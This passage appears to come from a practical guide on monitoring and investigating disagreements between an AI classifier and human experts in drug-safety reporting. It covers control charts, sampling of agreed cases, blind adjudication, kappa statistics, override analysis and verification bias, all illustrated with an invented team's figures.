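The number of disagreements varies from month to month by chance. Manufacturers handle the same problem with control charts, which plot a rate over time between two limits. According to *PCHART Statement*, the manual for the widely used statistics package SAS, the limits normally lie three standard errors above and below the average.

The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the usual rate and n is the number of reports. With a usual rate of 5% and 4,000 reports a month, it is √(0.05 × 0.95/4,000), or 0.34 percentage points. The limits are three standard errors either side of the usual rate, at about 4.0% and 6.0%. The team expects 200 disagreements a month and investigates if there are fewer than 159 or more than 241. If the underlying rate hasn't changed, a count outside this range will occur by chance about once in 30 years.

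These figures assume that the expert judges every report unaided. If the expert judges only a random sample of 400 unaided, the standard error is 1.09 points and the limits widen to 1.7% and 8.3%, so a rise from 5% to 7% would usually go unnoticed for a while. A team that changes the order of work also needs a new baseline.

The team should chart the two kinds of disagreement separately, because one can rise while the total stays the same. In the usual month, only the expert classifies 60 reports as serious and only the AI classifies 140 as serious. If both figures became 100, the total would still be 200, although the AI might now be missing many more serious reports. For reports that only the expert classifies as serious, the usual rate is 1.5% and the upper limit is about 2.1%, or 83 reports, so a month with 100 would trigger a review. In an example from CIOMS, if the AI turns out to be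 missing serious cases, people review everything it classifies as non-serious until they have understood the fault and dealt with it.

### The product that stays just below the limit

Suppose one product had 18 disagreements in 200 reports, or 9%, against a usual 5%. The standard error for 200 reports is 1.54 points, so the upper limit, three standard errors above the usual rate, is about 9.6%. The product's rate is only 2.6 standard errors above usual, so the rule does not flag it.

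Something may still be wrong. If this product's true rate had risen to 9%, a group of 200 reports would cross the limit in only about one month in three. But if its true rate were still 5%, it would reach 18 or more disagreements by chance in 1.2% of months. If the team has 20 such products, at least one will do so in about 22% of months. A count of 18 for one product is therefore weaker evidence of a problem when the team is watching many products.

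The team can decide in advance what to do with any group between two and three standard errors above the usual rate. It shouldn't lower the limit after seeing the result, because it would soon be adjusting limits to fit its suspicions. A sensible first step is to read the reason codes and one-line explanations of the 18 cases, which takes perhaps half an hour. If 14 of them came from reports in one language, the team has a specific suspicion to follow up. The next step is to apply a lower limit to that product the following month, such as two standard errors, which means 17 or more disagreements. A product whose true rate was still 5% would have a 2.4% chance of reaching that limit, and one at 9% would have about a 63% chance. The single-case triggers still apply, so a dangerous case can be reviewed before the product reaches any limit.

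Using the lower limit for every product from the start would catch problems sooner, but with 20 products it would raise at least one false alarm in about 38% of months. That may be acceptable if each false alarm leads to half an hour of reading, but not if it stops the use of the tool.

Chance alone can produce many such alarms, as hospital statistics show. Spiegelhalter and colleagues compared the change in MRSA rates at 168 trusts and found 16 outside the range that should contain 95% of them, when chance alone would put 8.4 there. They also criticise HealthGrades, a US rating system that marked hospitals as better or worse than expected if they fell outside a central 90% range. It put 10% to 15% of hospitals in each group, when chance would put 5% there, so between a third and a half of the marked hospitals were probably false positives. This share is called the false discovery rate, and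 statisticians can adjust the limits to keep it below a chosen level. As a rougher check, a small team can write the number of alarms expected by chance next to each month's alarms.

The formula also assumes that all products have the same underlying rate. Some will have vaguer reports and more disagreement every month, so a common limit would keep flagging them. Giving each product its own usual rate solves this, provided the rate is based on several months of data. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a trust in Somerset that had 37 MRSA cases in one year and, by luck, 23 in the next, and the 23 became the baseline for its targets. The trust then missed its target three years running, with 40, 41 and 38 cases, although these counts were only slightly above the original 37.

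A rejection rate near zero needs its own trigger. When experts see the AI's label first, they reject 3% of labels. For a reviewer with 200 reports a month, the control chart's lower limit would then be below zero, so no result could cross it. But a reviewer who normally rejects 3% would reject none of 200 in only about 0.2% of months. The team could set the trigger at no rejections in 200 reports, then use seeded errors to check whether that reviewer would notice a wrong label.

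### What a high override rate can't show

Hospital software has warned doctors about risky prescriptions for decades, so researchers know a good deal about how often doctors override its warnings. The override rates of 46% to 96% that Singh and colleagues cite come from *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies. A rate of 90% could mean that the alerts are useless or that doctors are dismissing good warnings.

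One of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues, shows why the override rate isn't enough to judge whether overrides are appropriate. Clinicians overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about kidney function, but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. Despite the similar rates, the allergy alerts needed better software, while the kidney alerts needed doctors to heed them. Each study in the review set its own criteria for appropriateness, so comparisons between studies are less certain than comparisons within one.

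Most of this research evaluates only the override. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) evaluated both the alert and the response for 382 alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records.

| | Physician's response appropriate | Physician's response inappropriate | Could not tell |
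|---|---|---|---|
| Alert appropriate | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert inappropriate | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Physicians overrode 355 of the alerts (93%), and 340 of those overrides were justified. The software was mostly at fault because it applied fixed rules without regard to the patient's condition. But physicians also overrode 15 of the 28 correct alerts. These errors are easy to overlook because physicians responded appropriately in 92% of all cases. When most alerts are wrong, a reviewer may be right nearly every time and still miss half of the correct ones.

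Park and colleagues chose 20 types of alert that physicians often overrode and left out drug interactions, so these percentages don't describe the hospital's alerts in general. The reviewers' judgments were also uncertain. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.47 for the alerts and only 0.28 for the responses. They resolved their differences by discussion.

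The study also shows that a log can overstate how often people accept alerts. The software had recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted. In at least 155 of these, the records showed that the physician reordered the same drug within 48 hours, which Park and colleagues counted as an override. A drug-safety assessor could similarly accept the AI's label on Monday and correct it in the database on Wednesday. The team should therefore compare the AI's answer with both the assessor's first response and the label in the database a few days later.

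### Drawing cases where nobody disagreed

All the triggers above depend on what the AI and the expert disagreed about or how often they disagreed, so they cannot find a particular case that both got wrong in the same way. In Park and colleagues' study, a review of overrides alone would have missed the eight cases in which the physician followed a wrong alert.

The team therefore needs an agreed-case sample, drawn at random from all reports on which the AI and the expert gave the same answer. The software should draw the sample after the decisions are final, and nobody should be able to remove reports that look easy. When the expert sees the AI's label first, the agreed cases include those in which the expert privately disagreed with the AI but deferred to it, and the sample is one of the few ways to find them. As in any adjudication, the reviewer should not know what answer the AI and the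 expert gave.

The team needs a larger sample to find rarer errors. If the AI and the expert are both wrong in a share p of the cases where they agree, a random sample of n such cases has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of containing none of these errors. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the team needs to choose n so that this probability is 5% or less.

| Share of agreed cases in which both are wrong | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
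|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If both sides were wrong 1% of the time, a sample of 50 would have a 61% chance of containing none of these errors. Reading 300 reports at six minutes each takes 30 hours. The team could spread this over three months, as long as the AI and the procedure stay the same throughout.

If a sample of 300 reports contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, which still allows for up to 38 wrong labels among the invented team's 3,800 agreed reports in a month. If the sample contains three errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, or from about 8 to 110 reports a month. A sample of this size can show that shared errors exist, but it gives only a rough idea of how many there are.

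The table also assumes that the reader recognises every error, which is optimistic when errors are rare. If the reader caught only 70% of them, the team would need 427 cases instead of 299 to have the same chance of finding an error that occurs in 1% of cases.

A report that the AI and the expert both wrongly called non-serious is more dangerous than one they both wrongly called serious, so the team may want to draw, say, two thirds of its sample of agreed cases from reports labelled non-serious. CIOMS advises giving priority to samples that test whatever has just changed, so after a model update the team would also draw more from the affected reports. It then has to record what share of each group it sampled, so that any later estimate of accuracy can weight each group by its share of the full pool. If the team reads one in 20 of the non-serious reports and one in 10 of the serious ones,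 each error it finds among the non-serious reports represents about 20 in the full pool, and each error among the serious ones about 10.

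## Investigating who was right and why

A full review has to establish which answer was right and what went wrong with the other. The invented team takes every case it has chosen through the same six steps:

1. Preserve the evidence.
2. Reconstruct what the expert saw.
3. Rerun the AI.
4. Adjudicate the case blind.
5. Find the cause.
6. Assign the action.

The team secures the evidence first, because rerunning the AI tool can overwrite its original output. It interviews the expert before anyone decides who was right, because an investigator who knows the verdict will find it hard to ask neutral questions. Neither that expert nor the owner of the AI tool should run the investigation.

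### What the expert had to go on

The case record holds both answers and the versions of the documents behind them. An investigator also needs things that can change without notice, such as the procedure in force at the time, the screen layout, the model's settings and, if the tool searches a database, the documents the search returned. The team should copy all of this on the day it selects the case and suspend any automatic deletion, because nobody can repeat the run once the provider retires the model.

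The investigator then opens the case in a test copy of the system, with the screen version the expert used, and goes through it as the expert did. The expert may not have known, for example, about a hospital letter that was available but two clicks away.

The file won't show everything the expert used. *Trust but Verify*, on the FDA's experience with AI in drug-safety review, notes that reviewers who assess causality apply clinical knowledge that may not appear in the report. The investigator therefore has to ask the expert about it soon, before the expert forgets. "What did you base this on?" is a better question than "Why did you miss the dark urine?", which reveals what the investigator thinks and invites a defence.

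### Rerunning the AI

*Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language models' answers vary from one run to the next. Four models judged 337 pairs of a drug and an adverse event, five times each, with the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is, at zero. The answers still varied between runs, a little with some combinations of model and prompt and considerably with others. So an AI that gives the right answer on a single rerun may still have the fault.

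The team should repeat the identical input, perhaps 20 times, and report the spread of answers. If the AI answers "serious" in 14 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying rate is about 48% to 85%. Even if all 20 answers match, the AI could still answer differently in up to about one run in seven. Ha and colleagues suggest that when five runs split 2:2:1, the team should run the model again or pass the case to an expert. Whatever the reruns produce, the team is still investigating the original output.

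Next, the investigator changes one element at a time. The table shows invented results for the fainting case, in which the AI had received the web form but not the hospital letter.

| Element changed | Input | Prompt | Model | "Serious" in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Web form | 14 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Source document | Web form and hospital letter | 14 | 3.2 | 19 |
| Prompt | Web form | 13 | 3.2 | 1 |
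| Model | Web form | 14 | 3.1 | 0 |

Adding the letter changes the answer, and going back to the previous prompt or model doesn't. The missing letter therefore explains the error, as the case record suggested. Changing one element at a time can miss faults that depend on two elements together. If the letter had made no difference, the team would have needed to try the letter with another model, because the current one might not be able to read scans.

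Asking the model to explain its answer is a poor substitute for these tests. The model will produce a plausible explanation, but this is new output that may not describe what determined the original answer.

### Adjudicating without knowing whose answer is whose

Adjudicators should record their own answer before they see either of the disputed ones. They work from the original documents and the written definition rather than the team's usual screen, because any fault in that screen would mislead them too. They then see the two answers in random order, without names. An AI's prose is often easy to recognise, so a colleague first reduces both answers to a label and the facts each relies on. The team can also mix in files from its agreed-case sample, so adjudicators can't assume every case is disputed.

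At least two people should adjudicate separately, with a third if they differ. Ha and colleagues took a majority vote of three experts and added a fourth when there was no majority. But more reviewers don't guarantee a reliable answer. *The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessments of adverse events does not improve* (2010) examined Dutch reviews of patient records and found that agreement was no better with two physicians per record than with one, even with a procedure for reaching consensus. Two people can persuade each other of an answer that another pair would reject, so the team should occasionally have a new pair review a finished case.

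Besides "expert right" and "AI right", adjudicators need two other verdicts. "Both defensible" means that the file has enough information but the rule allows either answer. "Cannot be determined" means that a fact is missing, and somebody should try to get it. Without these options, adjudicators have to pick a winner, and their guess is counted in the statistics as an error by one side. Such cases are not rare. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017), four experienced assessors in Cape Town could mark a case as unassessable, and did so in 13 of 96 judgments with one of the two methods tested.

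Adjudicators should also record separately whether each answer was reasonable given the information the AI or expert had. The AI was wrong to call the case of the man who fainted "non-serious", but that was a fair reading of the web form.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

When no objective outcome exists, the team treats the adjudicators' verdict as the correct answer, or reference judgment. Confidence in that verdict should depend partly on how well experts agree with one another.

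Raw percentages are misleading here, because two people who classify most reports as non-serious will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two pairs of experts each read 100 reports. Experts A and B each classify 20 as serious, and C and D each classify 5 as serious.

| | A and B | C and D |
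|---|---|---|
| Both choose "serious" | 15 | 0 |
| Only one chooses "serious" | 10 | 10 |
| Both choose "non-serious" | 75 | 90 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 68% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.69 | −0.05 |

For A and B, the chance that both choose "serious" is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and the chance that both choose "non-serious" is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. These add up to 68%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69. C and D also agree on 90% of reports, but they never agree on a serious one, and their kappa is slightly below zero. Researchers often describe 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, as in *Performance of a trigger tool for detecting adverse drug reactions*. These labels are conventions, and a "substantial" kappa can still leave many disputed cases. Fleiss' kappa extends this measure to three or more people.

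### How far drug-safety experts agree

Published kappas for agreement on causality range from close to zero to about 0.76. Many assessors use the scale of the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which has four grades from "certain" to "unlikely" and two categories for cases that cannot be graded. In Mouton and colleagues' study, assessors reached a kappa of 0.61 on 48 drug-event pairs with this scale, but only 0.27 with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart meant to make such judgments more consistent. The flowchart's developers had earlier asked seven investigators to assess 40 cases with an older questionnaire, the Naranjo tool. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* reports an overall kappa of 0.45 for that test, with values for pairs of investigators ranging from 0.27 to 0.86.

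The highest figure, 0.76, comes from the three experts in Ha and colleagues' study, who practised before the main study. They missed their target of 0.50 in a pilot round, discussed their differences, and then reached 0.64 on new cases. The cases differed each time, so practice may not explain all of the improvement. The experts also worked from structured data, which are tidier than the free text that assessors often have to read.

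Applied Clinical Trials' *Interexpert Agreement on Adverse Events’ Evaluation* describes a rare test in which some of the correct answers were known. Four experts judged 50 serious events in lung-cancer trials without knowing which treatment the patient had received, and all four agreed on only 32% of them. Three of the four matched the trial investigators' verdicts 70% to 74% of the time, yet their kappas were near zero. Twenty of the events occurred in patients on placebo, so the study drug couldn't have caused them. The experts attributed one, four, five and 14 of these events to the drug. They had been told to choose "related" unless they could rule the drug out, so some of those wrong answers were reasonable given the information in the file.

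There is less evidence on seriousness. In *Characterization of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions in Hospital* (Gautron, Wentzell and colleagues, 2018), pairs of pharmacists searched the records of 60 patients for serious reactions, a task that combines judging seriousness and causality. Their kappa was 0.58. In 12 instances only one pharmacist found the reaction, and after discussion the pair upheld nine of them. A reaction that one expert finds and another misses is often real, at least on this small count.

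Seriousness is probably easier to agree on when the text is short and the categories are clear. *Using Large Language Models to Support Content Analysis* compared an early version of ChatGPT with human annotators on 10,000 Reddit posts about a cannabis product, and the kappa for serious events was 0.96. Agreement also depends on the exact question. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, different doctors reviewed the same 19 records. Their kappa was 0.66 on whether an adverse event had occurred, but 0.03 on whether it was preventable.

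### Noise audits

In a noise audit, a team has several experts judge the same cases unaided, then compares their answers with one another and with the AI's. Suppose four of the invented team's experts each read the same 200 randomly drawn reports, which takes 80 hours in all. On average, each differs from the AI on ten reports and from each colleague on five. If the team replaced the AI with another expert, it would still expect about 100 disagreements a month among 4,000 reports. The estimate is rough because it is based on so few disagreements.

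If the experts had also disagreed with one another on ten reports, the AI's rate of disagreement with them would be no evidence against it. A better model probably wouldn't reduce that rate much, and the team should look first at unclear rules and vague reports. But the AI might still be worse than the experts. Two assessors may differ over borderline cases that hardly matter, while the AI differs just as often by missing deaths. The team has to adjudicate the cases to find out.

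Ha and colleagues' results can be read as a small noise audit. Their best model reached a kappa of 0.64 with the experts' majority, somewhat below the 0.76 among the experts, though the two measures are calculated differently and the comparison is approximate. The weakest combination of model and prompt reached 0.37. The best model did worst in the middle of the scale, matching only 28% of the "possible" verdicts, so a dispute over a "possible" verdict is a likely candidate for "both defensible".

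Experts should also judge some of the cases again months later. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, one team of experts reviewed the records of 25 patients again after a year and largely agreed with its earlier judgments on whether a drug had caused harm, with a kappa of 0.74. Agreement between different raters was much lower, with a kappa of 0.24. Experts can therefore be consistent in their own judgments and still apply different standards from one another. Mouton and colleagues saw signs of this too, since one of their assessors leaned towards "probable", another towards "possible" and a third towards "unlikely", whichever method they used. Telling such assessors to be more careful won't help much, and they need to agree on common standards instead.

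### The verdict on the 200 disputed reports

Adjudicating a label takes much less time than a full investigation. At six minutes a report, two adjudicators need 40 hours between them for the month's 200 disputes, plus some time for third opinions. The invented team does this once, as a baseline. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the adjudicators reach a verdict on every report, which a real team would rarely manage.

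| | Disputed reports | Expert right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the expert chose "serious" | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| Only the AI chose "serious" | 140 | 98 | 42 |
| Total | 200 | 149 | 51 |

The expert was right in 149 of the 200 disputes, or about 75%. The AI did worse mainly because it raised 98 false alarms, while the expert raised nine. But of the 93 disputed reports that were serious, the expert caught 51 and the AI caught the other 42. If the team had always followed the expert, it would have misclassified those 42 reports as non-serious.

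When only the AI classifies a report as serious, it is wrong 70% of the time, but the report is still worth a second reading. If the month's 14 hours of second readings caught all 42 serious reports, experts would spend an average of 20 minutes for each one caught.

Adjudicating every dispute every month would be harder to justify. *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results* reports that a similar effort made no difference to a stroke trial's safety findings. After the baseline, a random sample of disputes would be enough to notice a change.

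### Eight causes and how to test for them

The verdict doesn't explain the mistake. The table lists the causes worth testing. A single case may have more than one.

| Cause | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Missing input | The answer changes when the AI or the expert receives the missing document |
| Outdated source | The answer relies on a superseded version and changes with the current one |
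| Invented source | Nobody can find the document in the journal, register or database where it should be |
| Misapplied rule | The rule allows only one answer, blind adjudicators agree on it, and the wrong answer ignores one of the rule's conditions |
| Ambiguous rule | Adjudicators split, and each side can point to wording that supports it |
| Expert slip | The same expert gets the case right on a later blind reading and has no pattern of similar errors |
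| Expert knowledge gap | The expert repeats the error on similar cases, and colleagues don't |
| Interface | Several people make the same error on one screen, but not when they read the same case on paper |

Some causes are easier to see across many cases. To test for missing information, the team could compare how complete the disputed and agreed reports are. *Quality of Active versus Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* uses a completeness score called vigiGrade, on which 0.80 or more counts as well documented. If the disputed reports score much lower, missing information probably explains many of the conflicts.

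Having experts answer each part of an assessment separately helps to find ambiguous rules, because final verdicts alone show that experts disagree but not which questions to rewrite. Mouton and colleagues recorded every step their assessors took through the Liverpool flowchart, and two questions stood out. One of them got nine "yes" answers, seven from the same pharmacist. The assessors also reported that the flowchart gave no clear instruction for cases where the patient had died or where a second drug might be the cause.

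### Tracing one of the 42

The expert missed 42 serious reports, including the one about the woman with dark urine, who was taking a newly launched drug. It arrived on 10 September, and the expert classified it as non-serious and wrote "No hospital stay, no blood tests, patient at home." A second expert, who read the report without seeing either answer, also classified it as non-serious, so the team overruled the AI.

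In early October the investigator reruns the AI on the original form, and it answers "serious" in all 20 runs. When the investigator removes the words "dark urine", it answers "serious" in only two of 20 runs, so its answer depended on the relevant symptom. Two adjudicators, working from the form and the written definition, both classify the report as serious because possible liver injury is medically important even without a hospital stay.

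Missing input can't explain the experts' error, because they read the same form as the AI. Two people made the same mistake independently, so a slip is unlikely. The investigator shows the first expert an unrelated case with dark urine and asks what it might mean. The expert names liver injury at once, so the error probably didn't come from a lack of knowledge. Under the team's procedure, suspected liver injury is clearly medically important, so the rule isn't ambiguous either.

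The remaining possible explanation is the screen. Since an update in July, it has shown tick boxes for death, danger to life, hospitalisation, disability and birth defect. The box for other medically important events appears only when the user clicks "more", whereas the AI's prompt lists all six criteria.

The investigator tests this explanation on ten closed reports that were serious only because they were medically important. Four assessors judge them on the screen, and four others use a printed list of all six criteria. The screen group gets 17 of 40 judgments right, and the list group gets 34. The team then checks the other 41 serious reports the expert missed. Of these, 23 depended on the same criterion, and the remaining 18 need their own explanations.

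The criterion for important medical events is easy to leave out. *LiSA*, which describes software that searches medical literature for serious reactions, lists only the other five as the European Medicines Agency's definition, and its training data had a separate category for important medical events. A company that reused those labels unchanged could build the same omission into its AI. The second reading failed here because both experts used the same screen, which made their judgments less independent than the procedure assumed.

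### When a disagreement becomes a deviation

A deviation is a departure from an approved procedure or a legal requirement. Most disagreements aren't deviations, because two assessors, or an assessor and an AI, can follow the procedure properly and still reach different answers. The team should open a formal deviation when:

- it missed a legal deadline or sent a regulator wrong information;
- someone bypassed a required step;
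- a validated tool performed below its acceptance criteria;
- the cause could affect other cases, even if somebody caught the error this time.

The dark-urine case qualifies on the first and last grounds. The urgent report was due on 25 September, and the team sent it on 6 October, 11 days late. The fainting case qualifies only on the last ground. The expert was right and the report went out on time, but the intake step was dropping attachments from other files too.

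A deviation with a cause that could recur needs corrective and preventive action (CAPA). In the dark-urine case, the team first sends the late report and rechecks reports closed as non-serious since July, starting with those the AI had classified as serious. The corrective action is to put the sixth box back on the main screen, under change control. The preventive action is to check whether the forms for telephone and clinical-trial reports have the same fault. Each task gets a named owner and a date. A month after the change, someone repeats the test with ten new reports to see whether assessors using the screen now do as well as those using the list.

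Opening a CAPA for every disputed label would make the important ones hard to find among the paperwork. For a single error with no wider cause, it's enough to correct the case and record the finding.

"Human error" is a poor explanation for such cases, though investigators under time pressure will be tempted to settle for it. Two people did overlook a criterion in the dark-urine case, but the usual remedy is retraining, and the experts would have returned from their course to the same screen. The EU's guide to good manufacturing practice expects a company that blames human error to justify it, and to make sure it hasn't overlooked a fault in the process, procedure or system. "Model error" is no better. If the fainting case had been put down to model error, it would have gone to the software provider, who would have found that the classifier worked correctly on the text it received.

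The team can refuse to accept either phrase as a final entry. The investigator then has to name something that somebody could change, such as a missing document or a badly worded rule, or write "cause not found" and list what they tested. If the same kind of error happens again, the next investigator can start from that list.

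## Measuring whether overrides improve decisions

Adjudicators sided with the expert in 149 of the invented team's 200 disputed reports and with the AI in the other 51. The AI was wrong in about three-quarters of the disputes, but its error rate across all the month's reports was lower, because it gave the same label as the expert on the other 3,800 and that label was usually right. To know how accurate either of them is, the team also needs to know how often both were wrong, which it can't learn from the disputes.

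### From disputes to error rates

The team takes a random 380 of the 3,800 agreed reports, and readers who don't know the label judge them afresh. They find four errors. The rest is arithmetic:

1. In the disputed reports, the AI made 149 errors and the expert made 51.
2. In the sample of agreed reports, the error rate was 4/380, or 1.05%.
3. At that rate, all 3,800 agreed reports contain about 40 errors.
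4. The question has only two possible answers, so each of those 40 errors counts against both sides. The AI was wrong in about 149 + 40 = 189 of the 4,000 reports (4.7%), and the expert in about 51 + 40 = 91 (2.3%).

Four errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among agreed reports runs from roughly 0.3% to 2.7%, or 11 to 102 shared errors.

| | Disputes only | Low end | Best estimate | High end |
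|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors both made | 0 | 11 | 40 | 102 |
| AI wrong | 149 | 160 | 189 | 251 |
| Expert wrong | 51 | 62 | 91 | 153 |
| AI errors for each expert error | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The expert made 98 fewer errors than the AI in every column, because a shared error adds one to both totals. The disputes alone are therefore enough to show who did better that month. They can't show whether the expert was excellent or only better than the AI, and they exaggerate the ratio of the AI's errors to the expert's.

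The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the readers recognised only 70% of the errors in the sample, the best estimate of shared errors would rise from 40 to 57. Even if nothing else changed, the lead of 98 would vary from month to month, between about 70 and 126. It also depends on the adjudicators' verdicts being right.

### Overrides that help and overrides that harm

If the team always follows the expert's unaided answer, all 200 disagreements become overrides. The table separates these overrides by direction. Its last column weights a missed serious report nine times as heavily as a false alarm, using the invented weights from the earlier example of an expert who defers to the AI.

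| Expert changes the AI's label | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net benefit, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| From non-serious to serious | 51 | 9 | 450 |
| From serious to non-serious | 98 | 42 | −280 |
| All overrides | 149 | 51 | 170 |

Experts who changed "serious" to "non-serious" were right 70% of the time, but on these weights their overrides still did more harm than good. Such overrides would do more good than harm only if a missed serious report were less than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm (98/42). An average over all overrides obscures this, so a team should calculate the net effect separately for each direction of change before deciding how much freedom to give its experts.

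The result also depends on whether experts see the AI's label before they judge the report. When they do, they reject only 120 of the 200 labels they would otherwise have disputed and accept the other 80. The override log looks the same whichever 80 they accept, but the net gain can differ widely. If the 80 include all 51 reports where the experts were wrong, every remaining override corrects an error, and the net gain is 120 fewer errors. If the experts were right about all 80, the remaining overrides correct 69 errors and introduce 51, for a net gain of 18.

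### Seeing the truth only after acting

The hypothetical team could fill in these tables because adjudicators checked every dispute. In ordinary work, a team usually learns the truth only about cases where it made a particular decision, and the resulting distortion is called verification bias.

Suppose the team follows its experts and writes to hospitals only about reports it treats as serious. It will hear back about the 60 disputed reports that only the expert called serious, and find that the expert was right in 51 of them (85%). It will hear nothing about the 140 reports that only the AI called serious, where the expert was right just 70% of the time. The other 42 were serious but will stay in the database as non-serious, and the team will grow more confident in its experts because it sees only the disputes in which they were right more often.

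*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows that such a team may never find out. In its model, a machine and a human supervisor face a long series of cases, such as whether to perform a biopsy. Each case either needs action or doesn't. The machine makes a recommendation, the supervisor forms their own view, and either can be mistaken. The supervisor doesn't know which of them is better, so they start with a probability that the machine is. They weigh the two opinions accordingly, and act if the chance that the case needs action is above a fixed threshold. If they perform the biopsy, they find out whether it was needed. If they don't, they learn nothing about the case, and their belief about the machine doesn't change.

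After each action the supervisor updates that belief by Bayes' rule:

new odds that the machine is better = old odds × (chance that a better machine would give this recommendation in such a case) / (chance that a worse machine would)

In an invented example, a better machine recommends action in 90% of the cases that need it and 10% of those that don't, while a worse machine does so in 60% and 30%. The supervisor starts with even odds that their machine is the better one. It recommends a biopsy, and the supervisor performs it. If the patient turns out to have needed it, the odds become 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the supervisor's belief that the machine is the better one rises to 60%. If the patient didn't need it, the odds become 0.1/0.3, or one third, and the belief drops to 25%.

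### How learning fails

A supervisor can fail to learn that the machine is better when few cases need action. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 cases do. The better machine correctly recommends action in 90 of those and wrongly recommends it in 90 of the other 900. A supervisor who trusts the machine acts on these 180 cases. Each correct recommendation to act multiplies the supervisor's odds that the machine is better by 1.5, and each false alarm divides them by three, so one of each halves them. The supervisor therefore loses trust in a good machine, because its 810 correct recommendations not to act don't affect the odds.

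Eventually the supervisor goes back to relying on their own judgment. They act on some cases where the machine recommended against it, discover that the machine was often right, and begin to trust it again, until false alarms accumulate once more. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if the share of cases needing action is at or below a threshold, about 23% with the numbers above. Above that threshold, the supervisor learns that the machine is better.

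A supervisor can also make the opposite mistake, believing the machine is better when it is worse, if most cases need action. If 700 of every 1,000 do, the worse machine recommends action in 420 of them and in 90 of the rest. A supervisor who happens to trust it sees nearly five correct recommendations for every false alarm, never sees the 280 cases it missed, and may permanently conclude that the machine is better. This can happen when more than about 58% of cases need action, provided the threshold for acting is high enough that the decision still depends on whom the supervisor believes. If fewer cases need action, the supervisor learns that the machine is worse.

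ESMT Berlin's press release *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) reports that the work setting alone can keep people from learning when to rely on a machine. Nobody in the research model dislikes machines, so the mistrust that managers often blame for frequent overrides may not be the cause.

The model is mathematical, and its supervisor ignores some useful evidence. In the example, the better machine recommends action in 180 of 1,000 cases and the worse one in 330, so a supervisor could learn something about the machine's quality from how often it recommends action, without any biopsies. The model also assumes that the supervisor always makes the best choice for the case at hand and never checks a case just to learn from it. This assumption fairly describes most busy teams, and it is the one a team can most easily change.

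Experiments fit the idea that people need to see results. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the right answer after each question adjusted their reliance to the AI's accuracy within a few rounds. The researchers warn that such prompt feedback may be rare in real life. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants received no feedback on the AI's recommendations and on the whole did not learn over time. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of human-AI decisions, of which only six told participants how their decisions had turned out.

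### When an agency's decision is fair evidence

A company's regulatory team faces a version of the biopsy problem, because it sees an agency's response only to the filing it made. In the supplier change for a tablet coating, for example, the AI recommended asking the FDA for approval first, while the expert leaned towards reporting the change in the annual report.

If the company asks for approval and gets it, the FDA has found the change acceptable but hasn't necessarily decided that approval was required. If the company lists the change in its annual report and hears nothing, the FDA may agree with that choice or may not have looked at it closely. Only a letter stating that the change needed prior approval would settle the question, and it would show that the AI was right. So an agency is much more likely to correct a filing that was too relaxed than one that was too cautious. A team that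 always takes the cautious option will rarely hear that it was wrong, and may spend years filing for approvals it doesn't need.

An agency's later decision is good evidence about a disagreement when all of the following hold:

- The agency answered the same question that divided the AI and the expert.
- It had the same facts and applied the rules in force at the time.
- Somebody there examined the point and gave a reason.
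- The agency would have examined it whichever answer the company had acted on.

A routine inspection of randomly selected change records can find mistakes in either direction, while an inspection prompted by a complaint mostly finds the kinds of mistakes people complain about.

Even a reasoned agency decision doesn't prove which answer was right. The agency reads the company's argument for one answer and may accept it as reasonable without asking whether another would have been better. It may also consider matters that neither the AI nor the expert was asked about, such as a shortage of the medicine. Agency officials can also disagree with each other, as the FDA's did over eteplirsen. It is safest for adjudicators to record their verdict before the agency replies, and for the team to store the reply as separate evidence. If the reply conflicts with the verdict, the team should find out why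 before changing the verdict.

A team can sometimes avoid the problem by asking the agency for advice before it files, because the answer then doesn't depend on a filing. The team should describe the facts neutrally and not say which answer it prefers.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

Courts have the same gap in their data, because a judge who detains a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have come back to court. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around this gap in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of a large US city where bail judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The version of the tool they studied was in use from 2016 to early 2020.

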